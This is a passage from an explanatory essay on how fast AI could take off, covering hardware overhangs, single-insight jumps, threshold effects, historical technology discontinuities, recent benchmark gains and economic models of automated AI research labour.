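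Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 6* raised a different doubt about Bostrom's version. If hardware is cheap, useful and able to make up for weaker software, she would expect developers to have bought a lot of it before reaching human-level AI. Bostrom also suggested that a new human-level AI might improve quickly by reading the internet. Grace asked why it would not have already read most of the internet while learning to read.

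In the discussion of Grace's post, one person suggested that the ability to use these resources might appear suddenly, but conceded that this would need its own explanation. Another suggestion was that a human-level AI could earn or steal money for more hardware. That might matter a lot for a few people working in a basement, but much less for a project that already had a government's budget. Today's leading developers are much closer to the government-funded project, which strengthens Grace's doubt.

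### How much hardware is spare now

*From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (Newman, 2026) describes a large overhang of computing power before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Manufacturers were making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and the same kind of chip could train language models. Factories could switch to new designs fairly easily, and huge amounts of digital text were available for training.

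Newman reports that the world's AI computing capacity has grown about a thousandfold since the start of 2022. This is probably the best real example of developers using up an overhang. The growth was extremely fast, but it still took years because companies had to raise money, order chips and build data centres. They released a series of better models along the way.

By spring 2026, companies were short of computing power. In Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*, the policy researcher Lennart Heim said that if AI had 100 times as many users tomorrow, there would not be enough computing power to serve them. Makers of chips and gas turbines could not expand quickly, and the few companies able to build memory-chip factories were fully booked. Heim also said that developers avoid keeping many chips in reserve because data centres are so expensive that unused capacity wastes huge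 sums.

PC Gamer's *The compute bottleneck is massively under appreciated says Google AI Studio lead* reported the executive's guess that the gap between supply and demand for computing power was growing by a single-digit percentage every day. Even 1 per cent a day would multiply the gap by about 38 in a year, so the guess is better read as a sign that supply was tight than as a measurement.

However, companies could also redirect chips that are already in use. Heim cited reports that about 60 per cent of AI companies' computing power went to research and development. A company that moved all of its research computing power to running finished models could run about 2.5 times as many copies, but its experiments would stop.

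Much of the world's AI hardware is also outside the leading laboratories. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the five AI developers with the most computing power probably had access to less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025. Google and Meta together owned about a third, but used much of it for cloud customers and for tasks such as recommending content. A developer with a tenth of the world's AI chips would have ten times as many if it acquired all the others. That is a large increase, but far smaller than the one in the example of a method that arrives 20 years late, where there are 1,024 copies.

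A better method could still bring a sudden gain despite the shortage. If a discovery cut the computation needed to run a model by a factor of 100, the same chips could run 100 times as many copies, even if no chips had been idle. There may be a lot of room for such savings, since a modern data centre uses as much electricity as a small city, while a person uses about as much power as a large light bulb. The jump would then depend on how suddenly the better method arrived, and very little on a stock of spare chips.

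### A one-off step

Once the spare chips are in use, this route provides no further acceleration. In the example where the method arrives 20 years late, the project runs 1,024 copies on the first day but needs another two years to reach 2,048. The amount of AI work jumps by ten doublings, then goes back to doubling at the same rate as the hardware. A comment on Grace's post likewise calls hardware overhangs "one-off events".

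Running more copies of a human-level system does not make each copy cleverer. But a large enough jump could still be a sudden take-off if the copies together, or a larger version of the model, could do things far beyond human ability.

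## Jumps from a single insight or a crossed threshold

AI could also jump ahead if researchers found one missing idea, or if steady improvement crossed a threshold where AI could suddenly do something new. Neither requires spare chips or self-improving AI, though a hardware overhang could make the jump bigger.

### Humans and chimpanzees

The usual argument for a missing idea comes from human evolution. Humans and chimpanzees split from a common ancestor only a few million years ago, and human brains are roughly three times the size of chimpanzee brains. Yet humans developed farming, science and computers, and chimpanzees developed nothing like them. If such a small change in design made such a large difference, a small change to an AI system might too.

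Christiano answered this in 2018, and Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, quotes and criticises the answer in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. Christiano argued that a chimpanzee's survival depends little on designing tools or passing on knowledge, so evolution selected little for these abilities and may have left simple improvements to them unused for millions of years. AI developers, by contrast, are always trying to make AI more useful, so they would probably find such improvements early, and usefulness would rise more steadily.

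One reader replied, in *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)*, that simple changes of this kind probably did exist, and that the question was whether people would miss the equivalent changes to AI. Ngo thought they might, and gave only a 30 per cent chance that people would continually pursue every simple but powerful change. For example, AI researchers had dismissed neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons* in 1969. Developers also design only the outline of a neural network and leave the rest to training, so they may not see what is missing. Even if they know which ability they want, they may not know how to train for it.

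Ngo also suggested that culture may have become useful abruptly. If each learner copies a skill correctly 90 per cent of the time, the skill passes through about 10 learners before someone gets it wrong, compared with about 20 at 95 per cent. A small improvement in copying therefore doubles how long a skill survives, which gives people more time to build on it. AI could become useful abruptly in a similar way, even if developers never overlooked anything.

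The comparison shows that small changes to a brain can eventually have enormous effects. But it is a single case, and the effects came slowly. People with brains much like ours lived for hundreds of thousands of years before anyone farmed, because knowledge had to build up first. A new kind of AI could skip most of that wait by learning what people already know.

### Byrnes's case for brain-like AI

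In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, argues that current AI is missing an idea needed for superintelligence. He expects that language models will never reach it. He thinks someone will eventually discover a different kind of AI that learns roughly the way the human brain does, and that it will go from unimpressive to superintelligent in zero to two years.

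Byrnes's argument starts with the cortex, the brain's outer layer, which he describes as a more or less uniform learning algorithm made of about 100 million repeating units. Its design has to be simple enough to fit in the human genome, and it let humans learn to farm, do science and build rockets without any changes for each task. Byrnes concludes that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that nobody has found yet. He guesses that an AI built on it could run at human level and human speed on about one gaming graphics chip, and could even be trained on one.

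Byrnes thinks most of the work on a brain-like AI would come before anyone noticed. A language model becomes useful quickly by imitating human text, but a brain-like AI would have to learn from scratch. He compares such an AI to AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned board games by playing against itself. Getting a program like that to the level of a skilled human takes a lot of work, but getting it far beyond that level takes very little more. Byrnes therefore expects that once a brain-like AI could do anything impressive, making it superintelligent would take only 0 to 30 more person-years of research. In the *AI 2027* scenario, which assumes that language models lead to superintelligence, the same stretch involves millions of person-years.

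This would not require AI to help with the research. If the last stretch took 20 person-years, for example, a team of 40 people could finish it in six months. In Bostrom's formula, the take-off is fast because recalcitrance is low, even if optimisation power stays the same. Byrnes does expect AI to be good at AI research by the end, but thinks this would only shorten a period that was already short.

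Christiano's usual objection is that developers would have used any easy source of improvement earlier, to make up for weaknesses elsewhere. Byrnes replies that this cannot be true of every source, because something has to be the slow part. He cannot think of anything that would let a brain-like AI do impressive things but then hold it back from superintelligence for long.

That is fairly weak evidence, because bottlenecks are often hard to foresee. Language models also have a core simple enough to explain in a short guide, but developers needed years to get from the early models to today's. A new kind of AI might need just as much tuning. Developers might also combine it with language models or train it partly by imitation, which would produce useful intermediate versions and make the rise more gradual.

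Another objection is that someone would already have found such a valuable idea. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare, but points out that people took a surprisingly long time to put wheels on suitcases. His other example is the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical conjecture that was still unproved in 2025 despite a $1 million prize. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1*, however, argues that neuroscientists have long studied the brain without finding its core algorithm, if it has one, so there is no strong reason to think that AI is one simple insight away from superintelligence.

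Events since then have weakened one of Byrnes's premises. He expected language models to remain ordinary research tools, like search engines, rather than become autonomous researchers. By September 2026, OpenAI's newest model had helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics, according to the company's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. In November, AI proved the Riemann hypothesis. If there is a missing idea, AI may well help find it. If it does, the discovery would count as recursive self-improvement in the weak sense, even if people did all the work that followed.

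### A few big ideas or many small ones

Many researchers expect AI to improve through a long series of small ideas. If they are right, no single discovery would be enough for a large jump.

Anson Ho and colleagues had estimated that better methods made training language models about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which innovations were responsible. They started with a small modern model, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more computation the model needed to reach the same performance. Most components changed this by less than a factor of two. The separate gains multiplied to a predicted factor of 21.7, but the changes combined gave only 7.9.

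They then trained models of different sizes to see whether the gains changed with scale. Most did not, but the gain from replacing the LSTM, an older type of neural network, with the Transformer, introduced in 2017, grew a great deal. They also calculated the effect of a 2022 correction to how developers divide computation between model size and training data. The estimated gains below are for the amounts of computation that developers used in 2023. The gains multiply, so their shares are on a logarithmic scale.

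| Innovation | Gain in efficiency | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to an early Transformer | 352 times | 72% |
| Better balance of model size and data | 3.7 times | 16% |
| All other innovations counted | 2.6 times | 12% |

Together these account for a factor of about 3,360, which leaves a factor of about 6.5 in the earlier estimate unexplained. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that progress has been less smooth than the usual trend lines suggest, with long periods of small refinements between rare changes in design.

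The Transformer is good evidence that a single idea can matter enormously. It also did not depend on self-improvement, because AI contributed almost nothing to AI research in 2017. But it did not cause a take-off, partly because its benefits arrived slowly. By one estimate, a modern Transformer is about 77 times as efficient as an LSTM with the computation available in 2017, and even an early Transformer is 352 times as efficient with the computation of 2023. Developers had to spend six years buying more computation to get the full gain.

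If nobody had thought of the Transformer until 2023, efficiency would have risen 352-fold at once. That is more than five years of progress at the threefold annual gain Genewein and colleagues estimated. So an idea whose benefits grow with scale can produce a discontinuity if researchers find it late.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* makes the same point about late discoveries, but adds that they should be rare because such ideas get easier to notice as computation grows. Even a badly built Transformer would obviously beat an LSTM on the computers of 2026. However, this only helps if someone tries the idea at a large enough scale. Gundlach and colleagues warn that some ideas may look unremarkable, or even harmful, in small experiments.

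Byrnes used their results to support his view in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). He estimated that, apart from the Transformer and the 2022 correction, improvements to the core learning method had probably increased training efficiency less than tenfold since 2018. If researchers get close to the best version of a method that quickly, a new method could also go quickly from its first success to full strength.

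But Byrnes's own example suggests that small improvements also matter. Training a model to match GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019 and about $73 with a recent program called nanochat, a 600-fold drop. He attributes roughly a factor of 6 to cheaper hardware, 5 to better learning methods, 2.5 to fitting the software to the hardware, and 8 to better training data. No single idea accounts for most of the drop. Byrnes replies that brain-like AI would not depend on training data in the same way, and that the comparison with language models is weak evidence anyway.

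The evidence from Gundlach and colleagues has limits too. Their largest models had about 29 million parameters, so the figures for 2023 are extrapolations from far smaller models. They did not test changes in training data, and their study covers only the period before developers began training models to reason at length.

### A task with a hundred steps

Crossing a threshold can produce a sudden change without any big idea. Suppose a task has 100 steps and a mistake at any step ruins it. If an AI system gets each step right 95 per cent of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it completes the task with probability 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 per cent. At 99.5 per cent per step, the probability is about 61 per cent. Tests of single steps would therefore show only a slight improvement, even though the system had gone from useless to useful at the whole task.

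How sudden this is still depends on how fast reliability improves. Suppose the error rate halves every year.

| Years from the start | Reliability per step | Chance of finishing the task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 0.6% |
| 1 | 97.5% | 8% |
| 2 | 98.75% | 28% |
| 3 | 99.375% | 53% |
| 4 | 99.6875% | 73% |

Reaching 61 per cent takes about three years and four months. The threshold makes the rise steeper, but it doesn't compress years of progress into a week. Progress could still look sudden if a developer released a new model only every three years, because users would see the success rate go from 0.6 to 53 per cent in a single release.

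Real thresholds are less sharp, partly because an AI system that notices and fixes its mistakes can succeed before it gets every step right first time. People can also help by checking its work. A system that is 95 per cent reliable at each step gets through 13 steps in a row about half the time, so it is already useful to someone who checks it every dozen steps. In a footnote to *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Ngo similarly says that people can fill in for abilities that AI lacks.

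Tasks also differ in length. A system with 99.5 per cent reliability usually completes the 100-step task, but completes a 1,000-step task less than 1 per cent of the time. Average success across tasks of many lengths therefore rises fairly smoothly as reliability improves. For a threshold to cause a take-off, many important tasks would have to become possible at about the same time, or one task would have to matter much more than the rest. An obvious candidate for such a task is running an AI research project without human help. Crossing that threshold could have sudden effects, but mostly by starting a self-improvement loop.

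In a related dispute, Jason Wei and colleagues reported in 2022 that larger language models had "emergent" abilities that small ones lacked, with performance often rising sharply in between. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of these jumps came from how the tests were scored. If a test gives no credit for an arithmetic answer with one wrong digit, scores can stay near zero even as larger models get steadily more digits right. With partial credit, the same models' scores often rose smoothly with size.

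But some thresholds exist outside tests. No one can drive across a river on a bridge that reaches only 95 per cent of the way. So a sudden rise in an all-or-nothing score can reflect a sudden change in what people can do with a system, even if the system improved gradually.

### How often other technologies have jumped

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) examined 38 historical trends in about 21 areas of technology. The researchers extended each trend at its past rate and measured how many years early each new record came. Suppose a measure stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year. If it now reaches 800, it has made 100 years of progress in five, which counts as a 95-year discontinuity.

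AI Impacts found ten events that clearly put a trend more than a century ahead. Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32 per cent, had at least one such jump, and these jumps supplied 14 per cent of all progress on average. But AI Impacts had chosen trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so it treats the figures as a loose upper limit. *A prior for technological discontinuities* covers 50 technologies chosen less selectively, 12 of which had big jumps. Its author guessed that about four of the 50, or 8 per cent, would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard, and thought even that might be too high.

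Some of the ten events fit the idea of a missing insight. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes how physicists thought theory ruled out superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance, at temperatures above about 30 kelvin (30 degrees above absolute zero). In 1986 researchers found an unexpected type of material that worked at around that temperature, and the next year a related one worked above 90 kelvin. That put the temperature record 140 years ahead of its trend. Nuclear weapons combined new physics with a critical mass, and were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy per unit of weight.

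The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, shows how steady progress can produce a jump once it crosses a threshold. The flight was about four times as fast as the best passenger ship. Aeroplanes had been improving in speed and range since 1903, but they couldn't affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly the roughly 1,600 miles needed. If the Wright brothers' first aeroplane had had the range, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships.

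The two AI trends in the study were smooth. The ratings of the best chess programs never jumped by even ten years' worth of progress between 1984 and 2018. Accuracy in a well-known image-recognition contest didn't either when the neural network AlexNet won it in 2012, although many people consider AlexNet a breakthrough. But the contest had only two earlier years of results for comparison.

Grace found that single features of a product, such as the size of a ship, had 4.6 jumps of ten years or more per trend, compared with 0.7 for other measures. If AI is similar, a jump in one narrow ability is more likely than a jump in general ability. Jumps also tended to come with lasting changes in the rate of progress. Of 15 trends whose growth rate changed sharply, 14 had a jump at the same time as at least one of the changes.

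These figures suggest that large jumps are uncommon but not extremely rare. They are less informative about AI than they seem, because the study counted only jumps of at least ten years. On Genewein and colleagues' rough figures, a jump of just three years would be equivalent to a thousandfold increase in effective compute, which might be enough for a take-off.

### Sudden gains in 2025 and 2026

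One of the most striking recent cases is in mathematics. Epoch AI tests AI models on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard problems, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. The best score was about 5 per cent when Tier 4 launched in July 2025. OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro then scored 13 per cent, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, and GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38 per cent, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a revised version.

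Forecasters did not expect this. In May 2026, traders in Manifold's prediction market *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* gave only a 4 per cent chance of a score of 90 per cent or more by the end of the year. Their median forecast was between 60 and 70 per cent. But the rise came in steps, and each of the four scores is between two and a half and three times the one before. The scores were not evenly spaced in time and leave out other models, so they do not establish a trend, but they don't look like a jump without earlier progress either.

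Part of the steepness probably comes from the test. If most of the problems need similar levels of ability, a moderate improvement can bring many of them within reach together. The score also cannot go above 100 per cent, so it can't measure how far the system's ability has moved past the test. Leaked answers are another possible cause, since OpenAI has access to 28 of the original 48 problems and their solutions. The results for GPT-5.4 Pro, at least, showed no sign of this. It solved 55 per cent of the problems that OpenAI had not seen and 25 per cent of those OpenAI had access to, a difference that Epoch AI did not find statistically significant.

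The system clearly improved too, because AI also solved open problems in mathematics that were not part of any test. The gain in ability was rapid, but whether it was a discontinuity depends on the measure and the earlier trend used for comparison.

Scores can also change a lot without any change in the model. On ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether AI can work out unfamiliar interactive tasks, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard software connecting it to the test and almost perfectly with a specially made adapter (Buntz, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7%*, 2026). Comparing an old model's standard score with a new model's adapter score would therefore overstate the jump.

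The UK AI Security Institute reported an even sharper change in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026). Both OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network without human help in every run they completed. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards and used no active defenders, and a set-up error gave them extra starting access.

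This looks like a threshold. A model that gets stuck most of the way through a network still fails, so the success rate can stay at zero while the model improves. The gains were smaller on OpenAI's own tests. On ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, the success rate rose from 30.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 42.4 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. On ExploitBench, a similar test, it rose from 78.5 to 100 per cent.

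Those tests do not measure the separate steps of the network attack, so they cannot prove that the underlying ability rose smoothly. The institute had not planted a way into the network, and both successful models did original security research. GPT-5.6 Sol may have been unable to do such research at all, or may have done it too unreliably to finish the attack. In either case the threshold exists outside the scoring too, because an attacker either gets control of a real network or does not.

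AI-assisted research cannot be ruled out as a cause of either gain. OpenAI attributes GPT-6 Astra to years of research on several stages of training, and AI was already helping with research at leading laboratories while the company developed the model. Self-sustaining acceleration is a less likely explanation, since Cunningham and colleagues estimated that the feedback was still too weak for it. Measuring how much AI's help mattered would require estimating how much later the model would have arrived without it.

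## How automation changes the supply of research labour

Until AI could do research, laboratories could get more research labour only by hiring people, and they hired quickly. During 2023, Anthropic grew from 85 to 300 employees and OpenAI from 375 to 770, according to The Information. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff numbers at leading laboratories grew two- to threefold a year between 2022 and 2025.

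Estimates of staff growth vary by company and by source. *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* estimates that staff numbers grow by a factor of 2 a year at OpenAI, 2.4 at Anthropic and 1.4 at Google DeepMind. Using Epoch AI's counts, the post gets 1.7 for OpenAI and 3 for Anthropic. These figures cover employees in general, not just researchers. Epoch AI's *AI Companies*, the database behind some of the estimates, is meant to count full-time permanent staff, and many of OpenAI's are in support roles. If a company hires salespeople faster than researchers, its research labour grows more slowly than its headcount.

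Laboratories can't hire at this pace forever. A company with 1,000 employees that grew 2.3-fold a year would have about 64,000 after five years. Good researchers take years to train, and new staff need time to learn how a laboratory works. Still, *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* forecasts no hard limit on staff numbers before 2033. Computing power has grown faster than staff, at least at OpenAI, where Epoch AI estimates it rose about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. If chips can do the work of researchers, research labour could grow at least that fast.

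### Jones's equation

The economist Charles Jones published the usual equation for linking research labour to progress in 1995, as part of a theory of economic growth. Ord writes it as:

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

Applied to AI, the symbols mean the following:

- A is algorithmic efficiency, and dA/dt is how fast it rises.
- L is the amount of research labour.
- δ is a constant that reflects how productive each researcher is.
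- λ is the parallelisation penalty. When λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. When λ is 0.5, they make progress only about 1.4 times as fast, because they duplicate some work and spend time coordinating.
- β measures diminishing returns. When β is 0, the same labour always brings the same percentage gain per year. When β is 1, that percentage gain halves each time efficiency doubles.

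If β and λ are both 1, a laboratory has to double its research labour each time efficiency doubles to keep improving by the same percentage every year. If λ is 0.5, it has to quadruple its labour. Something similar has happened with computer chips. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that sustaining Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, takes about 18 times as many researchers today as in the 1970s.

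If the number of researchers stays fixed and β is above 0, efficiency grows more slowly than exponentially. A laboratory that relies on human researchers therefore has to keep hiring to sustain exponential growth, because improving its algorithms doesn't increase the number of people it employs.

### Replacing the labour term

That changes when AI can do research as well as people. A laboratory can then get more labour by buying chips, or by finding methods that let each AI researcher run on fewer chips. Ord replaces L with C · A, where C is the computing power that runs the AI researchers:

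dA/dt = δ · (C · A)^λ · A^(1−β) = δ · C^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

A now appears twice. Higher efficiency still makes further improvements harder to find, which is the effect of β. The extra A represents the whole feedback loop, in which higher efficiency also gives the laboratory more researchers, and it adds λ to the exponent.

Suppose a laboratory's chips can run 10,000 AI researchers, and these researchers double the efficiency with which the chips run them. The same chips can then run 20,000. If λ is 0.5, doubling the workforce alone makes progress about 1.4 times as fast. Progress keeps speeding up only if this speed-up outweighs the greater difficulty of the next improvement.

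The substitution assumes that AI does all the research. If some tasks still need people, the number of people limits research capacity no matter how much computing power the laboratory adds. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) proves this for one model of research.

It also treats two kinds of efficiency as one. For Cunningham and colleagues, A measures how little computation it takes to train a model of a given ability. But the number of AI researchers a laboratory can run depends on how much computation it takes to run each one. A method that halves the computation needed for training doesn't by itself allow the laboratory to run more copies of the model.

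Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, distinguish gains in the efficiency of running AI models from gains in the efficiency of training them. More efficient running gives a laboratory more AI researchers, while more efficient training makes each one better, because the laboratory can make a more capable model with the same chips. The equation is the same in both cases if effective labour rises in proportion to training efficiency, but they call that assumption "potentially questionable", and nobody knows how many average researchers one better researcher is worth.

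Ord says that when A measures efficiency, the equation describes a "labour explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion, since the AI researchers become more numerous but not cleverer. He suggests treating the result as something of a lower bound, because the AI could also work on making itself more intelligent.

### How AI researchers differ from people

Treating labour as a single quantity, L, obscures several differences between hiring people and running AI. The simplest is that an AI agent can work all 168 hours of the week, about as many as four full-time employees combined.

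Each agent can also think faster than a person, which can speed up progress more than a proportional increase in the number of agents. If λ is 0.5, ten times as many researchers make progress about 3.2 times as fast. Researchers who each work ten times as fast need no more coordination than before, so they can make progress up to ten times as fast if their experiments keep up. Chan and colleagues argue that automation could matter a great deal because AI progress would probably slow dramatically if today's researchers were ten times fewer or slower. That seems right, but the slowdown would be greater if they were slower. With λ at 0.5, a tenth as many researchers would make progress at about a third of the current pace, while researchers a tenth as fast would manage only a tenth of it.

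The quality of AI researchers can also improve quickly, because a developer that trains a better model can replace all of them with it. Cunningham and colleagues suggest measuring AI labour as the amount of inference compute multiplied by a factor for ability. Their figures imply that each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many AI tests, is worth 16 to 35 per cent more inference compute. Ten points would then be worth 4.5 to 20 times as much compute. These figures rely on older studies of different tasks, and on the assumption that enough weak researchers can always match a strong one. Chan and colleagues doubt this assumption, noting that even an extremely large number of mediocre researchers might not replace one genius.

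Skills also spread differently among AIs. A person who learns a new technique has to teach it to colleagues one by one. The economist Philip Trammell points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) that new copies of an AI start with everything the original learned in training, and can share code and records of experiments without years of education. The copies also won't leave to start a rival company.

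But identical copies of an AI researcher share the same blind spots. Trammell suggests that quantum mechanics might have progressed more slowly with 100 copies of Einstein than with Einstein and Niels Bohr. He thinks developers could eventually make AI researchers more varied than human ones, though they are currently much less varied.

Unlike human researchers, AI researchers run on chips that a laboratory could otherwise use for experiments. Suppose a laboratory has 100,000 chips and uses 10,000 to run AI researchers and 90,000 for experiments. It can double the number of AI researchers by moving a ninth of the experiment chips to them. If it runs eight times the original number, only 20,000 chips remain for experiments, and each AI researcher has a thirty-sixth as many chips for experiments as before.

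Laboratories have already started to move chips in this direction. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used to run coding AI for its own staff had grown 100-fold in six months, as Cunningham and colleagues note, so it must have been 1 per cent or less at the start. Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, values the researchers' usage at the prices customers pay. Doubling every month for a year would multiply usage by 4,096, so this growth probably reflects a low starting point and can't last long.

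OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that by June 2026, the heaviest 1 per cent of daily users at the company regularly ran more than 60 hours of agent work a day. That is more hours than a team of seven people would work in an eight-hour day, though an hour of an agent's time may achieve much more or much less than an hour of a person's.

### How many AI workers could the chips run?

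One way to estimate the size of an AI workforce is to divide the number of tokens a company's chips can process in a day by the number needed to do a day of human work. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* did this in two ways in October 2025.

Epoch AI first estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5 model processed about 19 trillion tokens a day. People think at around 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, so GPT-5's daily tokens would be equivalent to about 80 million workers. But a GPT-5 token may not achieve as much as a token of human thought. Epoch AI therefore also looked at software tasks that take people about an hour, on which GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens. On that basis, a full day of work takes 800,000 to 8 million tokens, and OpenAI could run the equivalent of 2.4 million to 24 million workers.

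Combining the methods gave a central estimate of 7 million, with a 90 per cent range from 400,000 to about 300 million. For comparison, the leading AI laboratories together employed roughly 10,000 people. But the estimate covers only tasks that GPT-5 could do, so it does not mean that OpenAI could have run 7 million AI researchers in 2025.

An older approach divides a company's computing power by an estimate of the computation in a human brain. It gives OpenAI about 100,000 workers, a seventieth of the central estimate. Both methods are imprecise because nobody knows how much computation a brain does, or how many tokens a day of research takes.

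Chan and colleagues asked how many AI researchers a single company could run once AI matched top human researchers. They estimated that OpenAI's chips for running models could produce about 10 trillion tokens a day. On a test of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens per run of up to eight hours. Counting each run as a day of work gives 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million if the token count per day of work is off by a factor of ten.

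These figures assume that an expert-level AI would cost about as much to run as today's systems. At $10 per million tokens, the price Epoch AI used for GPT-5, 500,000 tokens cost $5, or about 60 cents an hour over an eight-hour day. Greenblatt had earlier assumed that the first AI to match experts would cost $3,000 an hour, almost 5,000 times as much, which is the main reason he expected the equivalent of only about 20,000 human experts at first. Chan and colleagues also count all of the chips OpenAI uses to run models, so a company with that many AI researchers would have no chips left to serve customers.

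Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimated worldwide production of AI hardware from 2025 to 2027 using projected shipments of memory chips, which limit how much hardware manufacturers can build. That hardware could run today's best models for as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees work, or a cheaper model for as many hours as 8 billion work.

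| Estimate | What it covers | Equivalent in full-time workers |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt | One company, if an AI expert costs $3,000 an hour | About 20,000 |
| Epoch AI | OpenAI in 2025, on tasks that AI could already do | 7 million (400,000 to about 300 million) |
| Chan and colleagues | One company, if AI matches top researchers at today's running costs | 2 million to 200 million |
| Li and Bye | AI hardware made worldwide from 2025 to 2027, counting hours only | 140 million to 700 million |

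The number of automated researchers could be anywhere from a few times to tens of thousands of times the current number of human researchers. Most of the uncertainty is about how much computation one good automated researcher would need, not how many chips exist.

### How fast the workforce could grow

The rate of growth is a little easier to estimate. Li estimated in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity of the world's AI chips to run agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. Their raw computing power grew only 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The two can differ because an agent working on a long task has to keep a lot of information in memory, and moving that information often takes chips longer than the arithmetic does. A new chip that moves data faster can therefore run more agents without being much faster at arithmetic.

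Capacity may not keep growing so fast. Li expects the pace to slow. Josh You reports in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, after a surge in 2023.

Better algorithms would allow still more agents. If developers also cut the computation each agent needs by two-thirds in a year, a 4.6-fold rise in capacity would allow about 14 times as many agents. Chan and colleagues cite estimates that the price of running a model of a given ability has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task. Part of that fall comes from cheaper hardware, but they conclude that better software alone could multiply a fully automated workforce by 100 within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow 100-fold.

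Tenfold yearly growth is therefore a reasonable example for an automated workforce. It would follow if the stock of chips grew 3.3 times a year, an estimate Cunningham and colleagues cite, and efficiency tripled each year. A human workforce might grow 2.3 times a year. The table compares how fast each workforce could improve algorithms, relative to its starting pace, if improvements never got harder to find.

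| Yearly growth in labour | λ | Pace after one year | Pace after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 times | 1 | 2.3 times | 12 times |
| 2.3 times | 0.5 | 1.5 times | 3.5 times |
| 10 times | 1 | 10 times | 1,000 times |
| 10 times | 0.5 | 3.2 times | 32 times |

After three years of tenfold annual growth there are 1,000 times as many researchers, but if λ is 0.5, the parallelisation penalty means they make progress only about 32 times as fast.

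Nobody has a reliable value of λ for AI research. Chan and colleagues average historical estimates for three areas of AI and get 1.4. Taken literally, this would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress. That could happen because researchers help one another, but the estimates measure labour by counting published authors, so they can miss people in neighbouring fields whose work also contributed.

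### A jump in labour or faster growth

Automation could raise the amount of labour once or make it grow faster for years. These two changes have very different effects in Jones's equation.

Suppose that λ is 0.5, β is 1, and human labour grows by a factor of 2.3 a year. Efficiency then grows by a factor of about 1.5 a year. Now suppose that AI suddenly multiplies research labour by ten, after which labour goes back to growing by a factor of 2.3 a year. At first, efficiency grows 3.2 times as fast as before. But the easier improvements run out sooner, so the growth rate falls to 1.8 times the old rate after one year and about 1.1 times after five. Eventually, efficiency is about 3.2 times what it would have been and grows at the old rate. The jump has then brought progress forward by about 2.8 years, the time human labour would have taken to grow tenfold.

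If labour instead starts to grow tenfold each year, without a jump, efficiency growth barely changes at first. After a year, efficiency is growing about 2.1 times a year, and after three years about 3 times. The rate settles at about 3.2 times for as long as labour keeps growing tenfold. With these values, labour growth could roughly sustain itself if the stock of chips kept growing 3.3 times a year, because the gains from chips and efficiency multiply to slightly more than ten.

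Replacing people with AI would probably cause a jump in research labour, possibly a large one, and then make labour grow faster, because chips and efficiency grow faster than staff numbers. A very large jump could be enough for a temporary fast take-off. With λ at 0.5, 10,000 times as much labour would at first make efficiency grow 100 times as fast, although the boost would fade much sooner than in the tenfold example.

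Real laboratories would probably see less than this at both stages. Companies already use AI for part of their research, so some of the jump will have happened gradually before AI can do all of it. Sustaining tenfold growth also takes a constant supply of new chips, unless efficiency improvements alone can drive it.

### When more workers stop helping

Even with a parallelisation penalty, Jones's equation allows progress at any speed if there are enough researchers. With λ at 0.5, a million times as many researchers would make progress 1,000 times as fast, finishing a year's work in under nine hours.

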